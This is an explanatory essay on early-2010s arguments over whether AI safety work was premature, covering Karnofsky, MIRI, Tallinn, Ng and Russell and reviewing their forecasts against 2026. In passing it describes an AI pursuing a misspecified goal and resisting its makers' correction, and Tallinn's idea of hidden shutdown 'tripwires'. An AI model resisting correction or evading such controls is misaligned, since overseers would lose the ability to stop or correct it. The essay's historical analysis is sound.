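# Was AI Safety Work in the Early 2010s Premature or Intractable? The Objections, the Replies and the Verdicts Since

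## The dispute and the people in it

Between about 2010 and 2016, a small circle of charity evaluators, donors, philosophers and computer scientists argued over whether it yet made sense to devote money and careers to the dangers of human-level AI, meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do (also called artificial general intelligence, or AGI). Many of the sceptics agreed that the danger was real, or might be, but doubted that anybody could do anything useful about it so early. They had several reasons, and often gave two or three together.

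The worry was that someone might build an AI better than people at planning, programming, persuasion and invention, and get its goal slightly wrong. The AI would pursue that goal very effectively, and its makers might be unable to stop it because they would have to outwit something cleverer than themselves. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) includes a deliberately simplified example from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI managing a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. It does this without malice, by pursuing exactly the goal its makers specified. People who took such stories seriously concluded that someone should work out how to specify safe goals before anyone built such a machine, and most of the dispute was over that conclusion.

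### The parties

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was the research charity at the centre of the dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, and according to the *Timeline of AI safety* its first official purpose was to create a safe, self-improving AI. By 2011 its staff talked more about friendliness theory, their name for a theory of how to give a very powerful AI goals that are good for people. One of their main questions was how to build a program that can keep rewriting its own code without changing its overall goal. They also ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and the discussion site Less Wrong, where much of the argument took place. In 2013 the charity renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

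GiveWell, on the other side of the dispute, is a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded to find where donations do the most good. Its staff had concentrated on areas such as international aid, and the Singularity Institute fell outside their scope until they opened GiveWell Labs, which could consider any giving opportunity. That work grew into a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The partners called it the Open Philanthropy Project from 2014. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

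Members of both organisations were involved in the early effective altruism movement, a loose network of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good they can. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, listed the movement's four focus areas as poverty, animal suffering, the long-term future and the growth of the movement itself. AI risk came under the long-term future.

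People in this network judge a cause by three tests, which Karnofsky's staff also used. Importance is how much is at stake, neglectedness is how little money and labour already goes to the problem, and tractability is how much progress an extra unit of either would bring. Preventing earthquakes would easily pass the first two tests but fail the third, because nobody knows how to begin. Many people saw AI risk as a similar case. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2016 post that announced a change of course, Karnofsky wrote that he had long thought the cause important and neglected, and that his biggest reservation had been tractability.

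The old complaints that the work was "premature" or "intractable" both concern the third test, tractability, but they have different implications for a donor. If the work is premature, it will become more tractable, so the donor should save the money and fund it later, whereas waiting won't help if the work is intractable.

### AI and AI safety around 2012

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (Karnofsky 2012) took its examples of AI from the software of the day: Google Maps, Google's search engine, Apple's voice assistant Siri, the chess program Rybka and IBM's question-answering system Watson, which had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the year before. Each of these programs was good at one kind of task. Rybka, for example, played chess better than any human but could not plan a route. People had also put most of the skill in by hand. In an exchange with the Skype co-founder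 Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Karnofsky observed that nearly all useful superhuman programs were closer to being "written by humans" than to writing themselves from the rules and a goal. No program of 2012 could hold a sensible conversation on any subject the user chose, or turn a plain description into working software.

That was beginning to change, though few people outside the field could have known. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google Brain followed in 2011. In the autumn of 2012, some months after Karnofsky's critique, a neural network from the University of Toronto won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and many researchers turned to systems that learn from data.

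The safety effort was tiny. In February 2011 the Singularity Institute's staff told Karnofsky that the charity cost about $500,000 a year to run. It had four full-time employees, paid $36,000 to $80,000, and a handful of researchers and visiting fellows who received room and board and, in some cases, $1,500 a month. It had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. The safety effort was smaller than these figures suggest, because much of the staff's time went to other work. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality, and the Institute's president, Michael Vassar, was planning a panel of experts to make sense of research on topics such as nutrition.

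There was little AI safety work outside the Institute. Tallinn, who was looking for safety-minded research groups to support, knew of two to five, "depending on how you count". Muehlhauser named his own organisation and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford as the two working most directly on the problem in 2012, though Bostrom's had concentrated on AI for only nine months. A year or two later each had about $1 million a year, by GiveWell's figures.

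### From the first note to the first large bet

GiveWell's readers kept asking about the Institute, and Karnofsky answered in June 2010 in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. In the comments, readers argued that if human extinction is at stake, even a minute chance of helping is worth paying for. He called this Pascal's Mugging, a philosophers' name for arguments in which somebody invents a vast payoff, attaches a tiny probability to it and asks for money. He said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number, but not if it was an unsupported guess. The following year, the Institute's staff told him that they did not rely on that argument either, so it plays little part in what follows.

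In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and other Institute staff. He told them that he accepted many of their controversial premises but was far from convinced that they had the right team or approach. In May he talked with Tallinn, by then a donor to the Institute, by telephone and then over a week of emails. Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic ten years later, joined the call on the sceptical side.

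Karnofsky published his long critique on Less Wrong in May 2012, arguing among other things that friendliness theory was unlikely to work and even more likely to be irrelevant. Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), published in July, was the Institute's main answer to his organisational criticisms. The two sides stayed in contact, and in early 2014 GiveWell's staff began interviewing computer scientists for a "shallow overview", their term for a fixed amount of work on an unfamiliar cause. They paused it when they heard about an upcoming conference on the same subject.

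That conference met in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a new Boston non-profit led by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, organised it. Nate Soares of MIRI later called it the turning point when leading academics began to attend to AI risk. An open letter published the same month called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and its signatories included prominent machine-learning researchers. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research grants, and more than 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million. GiveWell published its overview in August 2015, more than a year after most of its expert interviews, and concluded in favour of preparing.

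On 6 May 2016 Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority. By then he had changed his mind about several of his earlier objections. He described the decision as a larger bet than Open Philanthropy was making on any other focus area that year, measured in senior staff time rather than in money. In August Open Philanthropy granted $5.6 million over two years to a new centre for AI safety at Berkeley.

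### Four objections and a separate complaint

During the 2011 telephone call, Tallinn compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one that looked nothing like what they imagined, in which case trying to defuse it might set it off. Karnofsky accepted that there was a bomb, but said that none of them knew anything about bombs and that a bomb squad might or might not be on the way. The sceptics were raising three separate objections, that the danger was unknown, that the remedy was unknown, and that others may be better placed to act later. Karnofsky also combined two objections in his 2016 post, where he recalled the fear that work on a technology "so far in the future, and about which so much is still unknown" would be futile. If human-level AI turned out to be ten years away, the objection about distance would fail, but the one about ignorance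 would still hold.

Four claims need to be kept apart:

- The distance objection is that human-level AI is too many years away for work on its risks to be worth doing now, as it would be odd for a twenty-year-old to spend weekends comparing care homes.
- According to the obsolescence objection, tools and knowledge that arrive before human-level AI will make today's safety work irrelevant, however many years that takes. Someone who bought a stack of paper road maps in 1995 for a drive in 2015 would have found a satnav in the car.
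- The feedback objection says that work with no way of testing whether it succeeds will probably fail. Few couples would trust their wedding cake to a recipe that nobody had ever baked.
- Under the no-directions objection, no concrete research problems exist on which to spend money or time. A volunteer who turns up at a building site before there are plans or bricks can only stand about.

A person can hold any one of these objections and reject the rest. In 2012, for example, the distance objection, which is the plainest meaning of "premature", was not among Karnofsky's main reasons. He listed the doubt about whether AGI was imminent with some other familiar doubts, and wrote that he would have found the Institute's case strong if those had been the only ones. A reply to one objection also need not answer another. A good list of research problems fully answers the no-directions objection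 but not the obsolescence objection, since every problem on the list might concern a kind of machine that nobody ends up building.

Karnofsky also thought that the Singularity Institute was badly run, which is a separate question from whether AI safety work was worth funding. He pointed out that the Institute had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of its $541,080 budget for the year. He also objected that it had few endorsements from people whose judgement would impress an outsider. Its staff, he thought, seemed to believe themselves unusually rational without achievements to show for it, and they spent most of their time on things other than AI or friendliness theory.

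One item on his list is easy to confuse with the feedback objection because he used the phrase "feedback loops" for both. That item criticised the organisation's staff for passing up chances to test themselves, for instance by selling speech-recognition or translation software, as he had suggested in 2011. The staff had answered then that publishing general advances in AI might bring an unsafe AI closer. The feedback objection is about the theory, and would apply even to the most capable team in the world.

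Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in 2011, had read the critique in draft and agreed with its criticism of the Institute's past competence. He reported that courts had ordered two former employees to repay the stolen money, that the Institute had recovered several thousand dollars of it, and that at least three staff members now checked the accounts. He admitted that the Institute had hardly tried to get endorsements. He defended the time spent on outreach by saying that a proper research team would need mathematicians who cared about the problem and at least a few million dollars a year, and that the Institute had to find both first. He still thought that commercial products would be a distraction and that donors should not walk away. He argued that reforming the Institute would be easier than starting a new one because it already had supporters and hard-won experience of an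 unusual kind of charity work.

The complaint about competence seems to have been largely fair, but it is weak evidence about the problem itself, since a disorganised group of half a dozen people would have produced little in 2011 even if the problem had been easy. Karnofsky told donors who cared about reducing the risk of human extinction to put their money in a fund earmarked for that purpose and wait for organisations worth supporting, which suggests he did not think the cause hopeless. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Muehlhauser later won credit for making the charity more professional and improving its reputation with donors. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in August 2016 and $3.75 million over three years in October 2017.

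## Whether human-level AI was too far away

The distance objection, that human-level AI is too far off to bother about yet, needs three premises:

1. Human-level AI is many decades away.
2. We can be confident that it is.
3. Work done decades before a danger arrives is worth little.

People often left out the second premise, but the argument fails without it. Someone who thinks the next flood is probably forty years off but could come this spring still has a reason to buy sandbags. Whether the third premise holds depends on the kind of work, which is a large, separate question. The first two are forecasts, and we now have a dozen years of evidence about them.

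### The sceptics and their dates

Andrew Ng, who had worked on AI at Stanford and Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the objection its best-known form. In early 2015, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People may settle Mars in a few hundred years and some may die of overcrowding, he said, but nobody can do anything productive about it today. He said evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he did not know which. In a Quora answer that HuffPost reprinted as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet". He was still using the comparison in March 2016, when Fortune (2016) reported that he did not object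 to other people forming committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

The 2015 interviewer had asked Ng more narrowly whether he expected sentient AI after another 40 years of progress. Ng gave no date, but said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and he cited machine translation as evidence. The best English-to-Chinese systems had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than a person who had seen a fraction of it, so people must learn in some other way. That was a fair inference about the methods of 2015, but it gives no basis for estimating how long the missing ideas would take to find.

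The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wrote in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014) that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that such an AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools more dexterous than ours, and enough insight into people to outwit them. He expected this to take thousands of scientists and engineers "most likely, centuries". With spectacular luck, he thought, the next 30 years might bring a machine with the intentionality of a lizard.

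Yet in the same essay Brooks called the time scale "a completely open question". He cited a study in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. The experts' predictions looked no different from anybody else's, and people tended to predict that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were writing. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. If so, his own "centuries" was also a guess, and the study is as much a reason to doubt it as to doubt a prediction of twenty years.

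Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, was less extreme. In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014), he said that machines would eventually rival human intelligence but that researchers had always underestimated the difficulty. He compared research to driving in thick fog, where researchers with a new technique think they are on an open highway but are really in a parking lot with a wall at the end. This had happened with early neural networks, hand-written rules and several later methods, and he thought it might happen again with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks behind the recent advances. Three years later, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) reported his view that researchers were still decades from matching the human mind.

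In March 2016, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed fellows of the main American AI society, who are distinguished researchers. He asked when we would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom had defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 of the 193 fellows contacted replied. None chose the next 10 years, six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never. Etzioni described anything past 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and took the result to mean that few experts saw a threat. He told Inverse, however, that the worry was reasonable on a scale of 50 or 100 years and more.

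The survey is weak evidence for the objection. Superintelligence is a higher bar than human-level AI, so the replies are a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. "More than 25 years" covers both 2045 and the year 3000, so the 54 people who chose it could have agreed with Ng or with Bostrom. One of them was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and a leading advocate of safety research. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni had counted Russell's answer as a vote against worrying.

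As a commenter on V_V's *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (2016) pointed out, the sceptics held two different positions. Ng thought human-level AI was ridiculously far away and forecasts beyond five years were useless. LeCun and Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, thought only that it was far from imminent, and approved of people thinking about the long term. Hardly any advocates of safety work disputed this milder view. When LeCun wrote that any danger was at least a few decades off, Muehlhauser answered that he and Bostrom had said the same all along. Bostrom had written in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that drew much of this criticism, that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Sceptics who thought human-level AI was decades away therefore still had to show why that meant nobody should start work on safety yet.

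In 2012 Karnofsky counted how far away AGI was among his lesser doubts, and GiveWell's critique did not rest on it. He had been plainer about this in his emails with Tallinn the year before, which were later published. In June 2011 Tallinn gave at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades and asked Karnofsky what he meant by "very very far in the future". Karnofsky found the estimate "not unreasonable" in substance and explained that he had meant technologically distant rather than distant in time. He expected many revolutionary narrow AIs to come before AGI even if AGI came within 20 years, which is the obsolescence objection.

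### What the forecasts of the time implied

The best-known evidence was a survey that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute ran in 2012 and 2013. Ord, a philosopher at the same institute, reported that the 174 experts' median estimate for the year by which there was an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among those in a "top 100" group of AI researchers, the median was 2050. According to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), the question concerned AI able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The top-cited researchers strongly expected such AI this century but thought it very hard to say when.

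These numbers support the first premise, since 2040 was 27 years away. Ord himself concluded that most of the risk was something like 25 to 35 years away. But the typical respondent also saw a 50% chance of human-level AI arriving before 2040, so the premise depends on how much of that probability fell long before then.

Suppose someone in 2013 gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, and the same chance of arriving in each year if it had not arrived already. That yearly chance would be about 2.5%, which adds up to 23% over the first ten years. With an even chance by 2050, the ten-year figure would be 17%. A constant yearly chance may be too high for the early years, because a technology that still needs several inventions is unlikely to arrive next year. But a bell curve centred on 2040, with a standard deviation of 12 years, would still give about 7% to the first ten years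 and more than 20% to the years up to 2031.

Tallinn's "at least 10%" by 2031 looks cautious beside these curves. For the chance of early arrival to be small enough for a donor to ignore, a sceptic had to believe in both a late date and a narrow spread around it, and nobody offered evidence for a narrow spread. Armstrong and Sotala's collection of failed predictions is evidence for a wide one. Whether a chance of about 10% is enough to act on is a separate question.

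There was a case for expecting human-level AI later. Bostrom thought the medians from his own survey gave too little probability to late arrival, and Russell agreed with the fellows who said more than 25 years. But neither was confident that it would arrive late, so both could hold these views and still want research to start.

Many researchers nevertheless agreed with the sceptics that the work was not a priority. In a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, reported by Slate Star Codex, 63% rated work on the problem at that time as less valuable or much less valuable than work on other problems in the field, and 28% rated it as equally valuable. The answers do not show how many gave their rating because they thought human-level AI was far away. Some may have thought that the problem would be easy, or that nothing could be done about it yet.

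### Russell's replies

Russell answered the sceptics mostly by analogy, and his analogies do different jobs.

Russell took his first argument from the history of nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction while crossing a road in London. Russell put this example to Brooks in *Of myths and moonshine* in November 2014, arguing that the gap between an expert calling something impossible and someone finding a way to do it may be hours rather than centuries.

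The Rutherford anecdote weakens the second premise, that we can be confident of a late date, but it is much weaker evidence that human-level AI was near. Szilard had only an idea in 1933. He demonstrated the neutron-induced reaction in uranium in March 1939, and there was no bomb until 1945. The anecdote is also a selected example, as is LeCun's list of techniques that stalled, which is selected in the other direction. Rutherford's claim was also narrower than the anecdote suggests. He said it was moonshine to think we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". He was right about the means of 1933, much as Ng was right that the algorithms of 2015 were not enough, but neither knew how soon somebody would find better ones.

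The second analogy is about lead time. Russell wrote in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work. When to begin depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the danger comes, and we can't say in advance how long the solution will take. This is correct, and it refutes the claim that a distant date is enough to show that work is premature. Dafoe and Russell had argued similarly in 2016 that we don't ignore climate change just because the worst of it is more than 25 years off.

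Both comparisons, however, make the case for early work look stronger than it is. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and estimate its mass, and engineers know roughly what it takes to deflect one. Climate scientists can measure the warming, and each tonne of carbon dioxide we emit today adds to the damage later. Nobody in 2015 could have described a human-level AI in comparable detail. A sceptic can accept everything Russell said about the asteroid and still object that there was nothing definite to work on, but this replaces the objection that human-level AI was too far away.

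Russell also replied to Ng's Mars comparison. He argued that it works partly because moving billions of people to Mars is so implausible, whereas governments and companies were already spending heavily to build more capable AI. He compared AI development instead to a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought of what people would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

The two stories differ in when the trouble starts. Overpopulation would build up visibly over generations, long after the first landing, while a lack of air would kill settlers on the first day. Ng's version is closer if AI becomes dangerous gradually, after it is in wide use and while people can still correct it. Russell's is closer if a system clever enough to be very useful is also clever enough to resist correction. The first landing might be centuries away in either version, so Russell's story is compatible with Ng's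 timeline. It shows only that settlers must prepare in advance for what they will need on arrival. It also makes the necessary preparations look more obvious than they were, since everybody knows that people need air, but in 2015 people still disagreed about what preparations AI required.

### The forecasts against 2026

Ng's and Brooks's predictions have done badly so far. Brooks wrote in 2014 that deep learning might find a category in videos that correlates with cats, but that it did little towards "knowing" what a cat is as distinct from a dog, or that both are much more like each other than like a salamander. He also wrote that it didn't help a machine explain how it knew something, or say what would follow if that knowledge were false. Any leading chatbot of 2026 can answer all of these questions in ordinary language. Whether it "knows" the answers is debatable, but engineers got it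 to give them within a decade, not centuries, mainly by extending the technique Brooks had thought insufficient. His requirement of dexterous hands has held up better, because robots remain far behind software.

Ng's translation example has aged similarly. He was right that people learn differently, since today's systems still learn from vastly more text than a person reads. But those systems can now translate well, hold a conversation on almost any subject and write working software from a plain description. Deep learning may yet hit LeCun's wall, but it had not done so by the end of 2026.

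Etzioni later made his position easier to test. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the warning signs of approaching AGI that he proposed in *MIT Technology Review*: programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, such as using common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Two or three of these signs have now appeared, at least in part. Language models do well on the pronoun puzzles, and Waymo's taxis carry passengers with no driver, though only in the areas the company serves. AI agents can turn a loosely stated goal into a training task and run it, at least for familiar kinds of problem. Whether AI doctors exist yet depends on how much independence the word "doctor" implies.

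Whether human-level AI has arrived depends on the definition. Someone from 2012 who talked to a current system for an hour might well say that it had. It has not arrived by the standard of the 2012–13 survey, which covers most human professions, because no robot does nursing, cooking or bricklaying as well as a typical worker. The answer is harder to judge if the definition covers nearly all *intellectual* work. Models beat most professionals on many well-defined problems, but a firm cannot give one an arbitrary office job for a year and expect it to manage as a competent employee would.

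In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He wrote that AI was already smart enough in one sense, since it could answer quantum physics problems harder than most office work, but it was held back because it got confused, made things up, and was poor at acting on its own and understanding its situation. He relied on measurements by the evaluation group METR of the length of tasks AI can finish, which has been growing exponentially. Progress could be faster if AI improves AI, which he called one of the biggest blank spots in his model, or slower if computing power runs short around 2028 or the current methods reach some limit.

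Alexander's median is six years earlier than that of the 2012–13 respondents and 16 years earlier than that of their top-100 group, though his target is easier because it leaves out manual work. One blogger's forecast is weaker evidence than a survey, and Alexander leans towards the early side. He mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and names other informed people who allow for dates after 2045. Even so, the old medians look reasonable, while the confident claims that human-level AI was centuries away look wrong. The spread in Alexander's figures suggests how little anyone could have been sure of in 2015, when there was much less evidence.

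Etzioni's fellows also have a mixed record. None of them expected superintelligence by March 2026, and it has not appeared. But in the scenario Alexander thinks most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and superintelligence in the late 2030s, before Etzioni's 25-year horizon ends in March 2041. Only six of the 80 fellows expected superintelligence by then. Tallinn's two decades end in June 2031, and on Alexander's figures the chance of AGI by that date is between 25% and 50%, up from 10%.

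## Whether later tools would make early work obsolete

Karnofsky thought early safety work would probably go to waste even if human-level AI came within 20 years, because better tools for it would arrive before the AI did. He made this argument to Tallinn in 2011 and developed it in the third objection of his 2012 critique. Most of it can now be tested.

### Designing Facebook before the Internet

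The argument came up early in the telephone call between Karnofsky and Tallinn. Tallinn wanted the Singularity Institute to develop tools such as "tripwires", automatic mechanisms, hidden from an AGI, that would shut it down if it behaved unexpectedly. He admitted that their value was hard to judge because nobody knew when they would be needed. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his problem, and that the work seemed a bit like trying to design Facebook before anyone used the Internet, or even before the computer existed.

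He expected people working with computers to outdo unaided people in any field before computers could do so alone, and he thought this would also be true of the study of intelligence. His argument has three steps:

1. Nobody can use a theory of AGI safety until someone is able to build an AGI.
2. By then, researchers will have AI tools that make them much better at producing such theory.
3. They will therefore be able to work out again, quickly and cheaply, anything that people work out now.

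Karnofsky wrote that people who develop knowledge for the age of AGI are "almost guaranteeing" that later tools will make their work obsolete. The argument does not depend on a particular timeline, and it does not apply to all research. A cancer researcher in 2011 could also expect better tools, but patients would benefit from the results in the meantime.

He gave Tallinn examples of such tools. A "philosopher AI" that could do only philosophy, but at a superhuman level, might quickly overtake everything the Institute had written. An AI that specialised in psychology might show that the people who eventually built AGI would ignore friendliness theory, however good it was. Or a team with powerful narrow AI might develop superweapons, take control of the world's resources and stop anyone else from building an AGI.

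Karnofsky expected better tools to answer the Institute's questions, but Amodei had a more radical doubt and suspected that they were the wrong questions. He found the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that he thought they most likely would not apply at all to what actually happened, which was why he doubted the comparison to defusing a bomb. He also suggested that Google, Facebook or a similar company might within a few years discover something that changed people's opinion of what intelligent systems are. Tallinn thought this unlikely for any such company except Google, and thought neuroscientists and AGI start-ups were more likely sources. By the end of the exchange, Karnofsky thought it most likely that narrow AI would overtake the Institute's work, but he also saw a very strong possibility that they all had the framework wrong.

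In 2012 Karnofsky argued that the usefulness of friendliness theory depended heavily on a sudden jump from programs that excel at one task to a program that excels at everything. He thought it more likely that specialised programs would overtake people in one field after another. People using those programs could eventually prepare for AGI so much better that any earlier theory would be useless.

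He thought the theory might be redundant even after a sudden jump, because programmers often cannot distinguish a program's intelligence from its good behaviour. He had the impression that IBM's engineers had judged Watson's intelligence by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, and that Apple's could judge Siri's only by how helpful it was. A successful AGI might therefore already be friendly. He considered it over 90% likely that the Institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would end up seeming "essentially nonsensical, irrelevant and/or unimportant".

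### Google Maps as a model for AGI

The Institute pictured an AGI as an agent, a program that works out which action best serves its goal and then takes that action. Karnofsky pictured a tool like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, ask for another or ignore it. A tool AGI would also calculate which action scores highest, but it would show that action to the user with a summary of the likely consequences instead of carrying it out. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate the calculating from the acting in nearly all modern software, so he took the tool as his default picture of a future AGI too.

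An AGI of this kind would have no goal of its own that people had to get right. Its users could ask it how to build a safe agent, check its reasoning, and test a proposed goal before giving any program the power to act. Karnofsky's main argument covered the case in which specialised AIs came first and made the Institute's work obsolete. If an AGI came suddenly instead, he thought it would probably be a tool and would make the work obsolete too. He accepted that a greedy or malicious owner could do terrible things with such a machine, but doubted that such an owner would bother with friendliness theory.

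### What Tallinn, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky answered

Tallinn objected to talking about guarantees and asked for probabilities instead. He agreed that a better-equipped team might overtake the Institute, but said nobody should assume that one would appear, any more than they should assume that an asteroid would hit the Earth that afternoon. He wanted a plausible account of who would build the tools and apply them to safety, since the narrow AI developers he had met were mostly unaware of the problem. Karnofsky thought there were many plausible accounts, including the philosopher AI. He explained that by "almost guaranteeing" he had meant about as high a probability as he was willing to give on questions like these.

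Tallinn then listed what would have to be true for the Google Maps AGI to make the Institute's work worthless. It would have to be the first kind of AGI anyone built, it would have to be impossible to use it to create a more dangerous kind, its calculations would have to have no harmful side effects, and none of the Institute's work could apply to it. He thought Karnofsky must be at least 99% sure of nearly all this. He himself gave it a probability of less than 10% because of "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1% once he had weighed the other evidence.

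The arithmetic supports his caution. Four independent conditions that are each 90% likely have only a 66% chance of all being true, and to be 99% sure of all four, someone would need to be about 99.75% sure of each. But the same method also weakens the Institute's case, because its work would matter only if AGI came before the better tools, came as an agent, and was built by people who knew the theory and chose to use it. Karnofsky pointed out that anyone can rephrase any prediction as a long string of conditions. Somebody who expects to be at work by nine tomorrow is assuming that the alarm will ring, the train will run and the office will be open. We learn little from the number of conditions until we know how likely each one is, and the two men had different intuitions about that. Karnofsky also gave the Google Maps AGI only a small share of the total probability, so even a complete refutation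 of it would have left most of his case intact.

Tallinn and Karnofsky also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Tallinn argued that human intelligence has already transformed the planet, so machines as far above us as we are above insects would surely transform it again, and that people who said the Institute's work couldn't be useful should have to prove it. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, for whom doing nothing is much worse than trying something at a bad time. This is a good reason to act on a modest chance of success, but it doesn't show which action to take, and Karnofsky's complaint was about the Institute's particular work.

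Muehlhauser replied in July 2012 that the Institute wanted specialists who could, among other things, judge which research later developments were likely to make obsolete, rather than a team that would develop one approach and hope it stayed relevant. He argued that any AGI would be a mathematical object with huge consequences, so the world needed experts on the consequences of such objects, whatever their design.

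Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) similarly argued that the people who could make an agent safe would also be the people to make a planning tool safe, just as someone who can optimise sales for an orange company can do it for a banana company. The tool would have to model the world, understand what its user wanted, choose among far more plans than it could check, and explain its choice, and each step could go wrong. If it recommended a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, no human could verify that the protein would fold as predicted. Yudkowsky thought a philosopher AI would be as hard to build as a friendly one, since its owner could ask it which AI to build. Its programmers would also struggle to know whether to believe its answers, because they can test a chess program by whether it wins but have no such test for a theory of ethics.

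These replies are a good defence of training people but a weaker defence of the theory those people would write. Even if better tools made every theorem from 2011 worthless, the people who proved them could still be among the best people to use those tools. Karnofsky fairly answered that an organisation with such a broad mission had to meet a higher standard, because donors could no longer check its progress against anything specific.

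Early work would be worthless only if better tools arrived well before AGI, somebody applied them to safety, and people could trust the answers. The Institute's defenders needed only a reasonable chance that one of these conditions would fail, and some reason to think their own work would help if it did. Even Karnofsky's figure left up to a 10% chance of such a failure, and investors in new drugs and new companies regularly back projects that will probably fail. But the work also had to succeed if it turned out to be relevant, and Karnofsky doubted that it would.

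### General models came first

Amodei's guess about the big companies was good. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, and it changed most people's opinion of what an intelligent system would look like. Tallinn was also partly right, since AGI start-ups such as OpenAI did much to turn the design into general-purpose models.

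Karnofsky got the order of events mostly wrong. Some specialised programs have been excellent, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But no separate philosopher AI or psychologist AI appeared, and people who want help with philosophy or psychology now ask the same general model that writes their code. His argument looked strongest if the helpful tools were narrow and AGI came much later, but a general model that helps with safety research is also an early version of the AGI that people are trying to make safe.

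He was also wrong about how people would build general AI. In 2011 he found it hard to imagine that a machine could learn general intelligence by trial and error, because that seemed to require a perfect simulation of the whole world. He thought programmers would probably have to understand and formalise general intelligence first. Instead, developers trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text and got general abilities that they can only partly explain.

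This weakens the idea that users could inspect a tool's reasoning. In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky sketched how this might work with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal AI that would need unlimited computing power. A program would calculate AIXI's plan, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, and the programmers would keep adjusting it until the plan looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts by combining a gigantic number of possible programs, and that its makers would have no idea what those programs represented. Today's models work differently, but their makers have a similar difficulty knowing what the models' internal workings represent.

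### Tools became agents

The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 were close to what Karnofsky had described. The user asked, the program answered, and nothing else happened unless the user acted on the answer. In April 2023 the Less Wrong discussion *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* credited him with foreseeing something like generative AI so early, but gave more credit to the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who had predicted that people would turn such tools into agents. By 2026 agents were a standard product of the leading AI companies. Karnofsky later retreated from this part of his critique.

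Tallinn had written in May 2011 that a machine that makes predictions would start to act if someone simply connected it to a trivial "master" program. Karnofsky replied that hooking Google Maps up to drive your car was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person. Many of today's agents work much as Tallinn described. A language model proposes a step, an ordinary program carries it out and reports the result, and the model proposes the next step.

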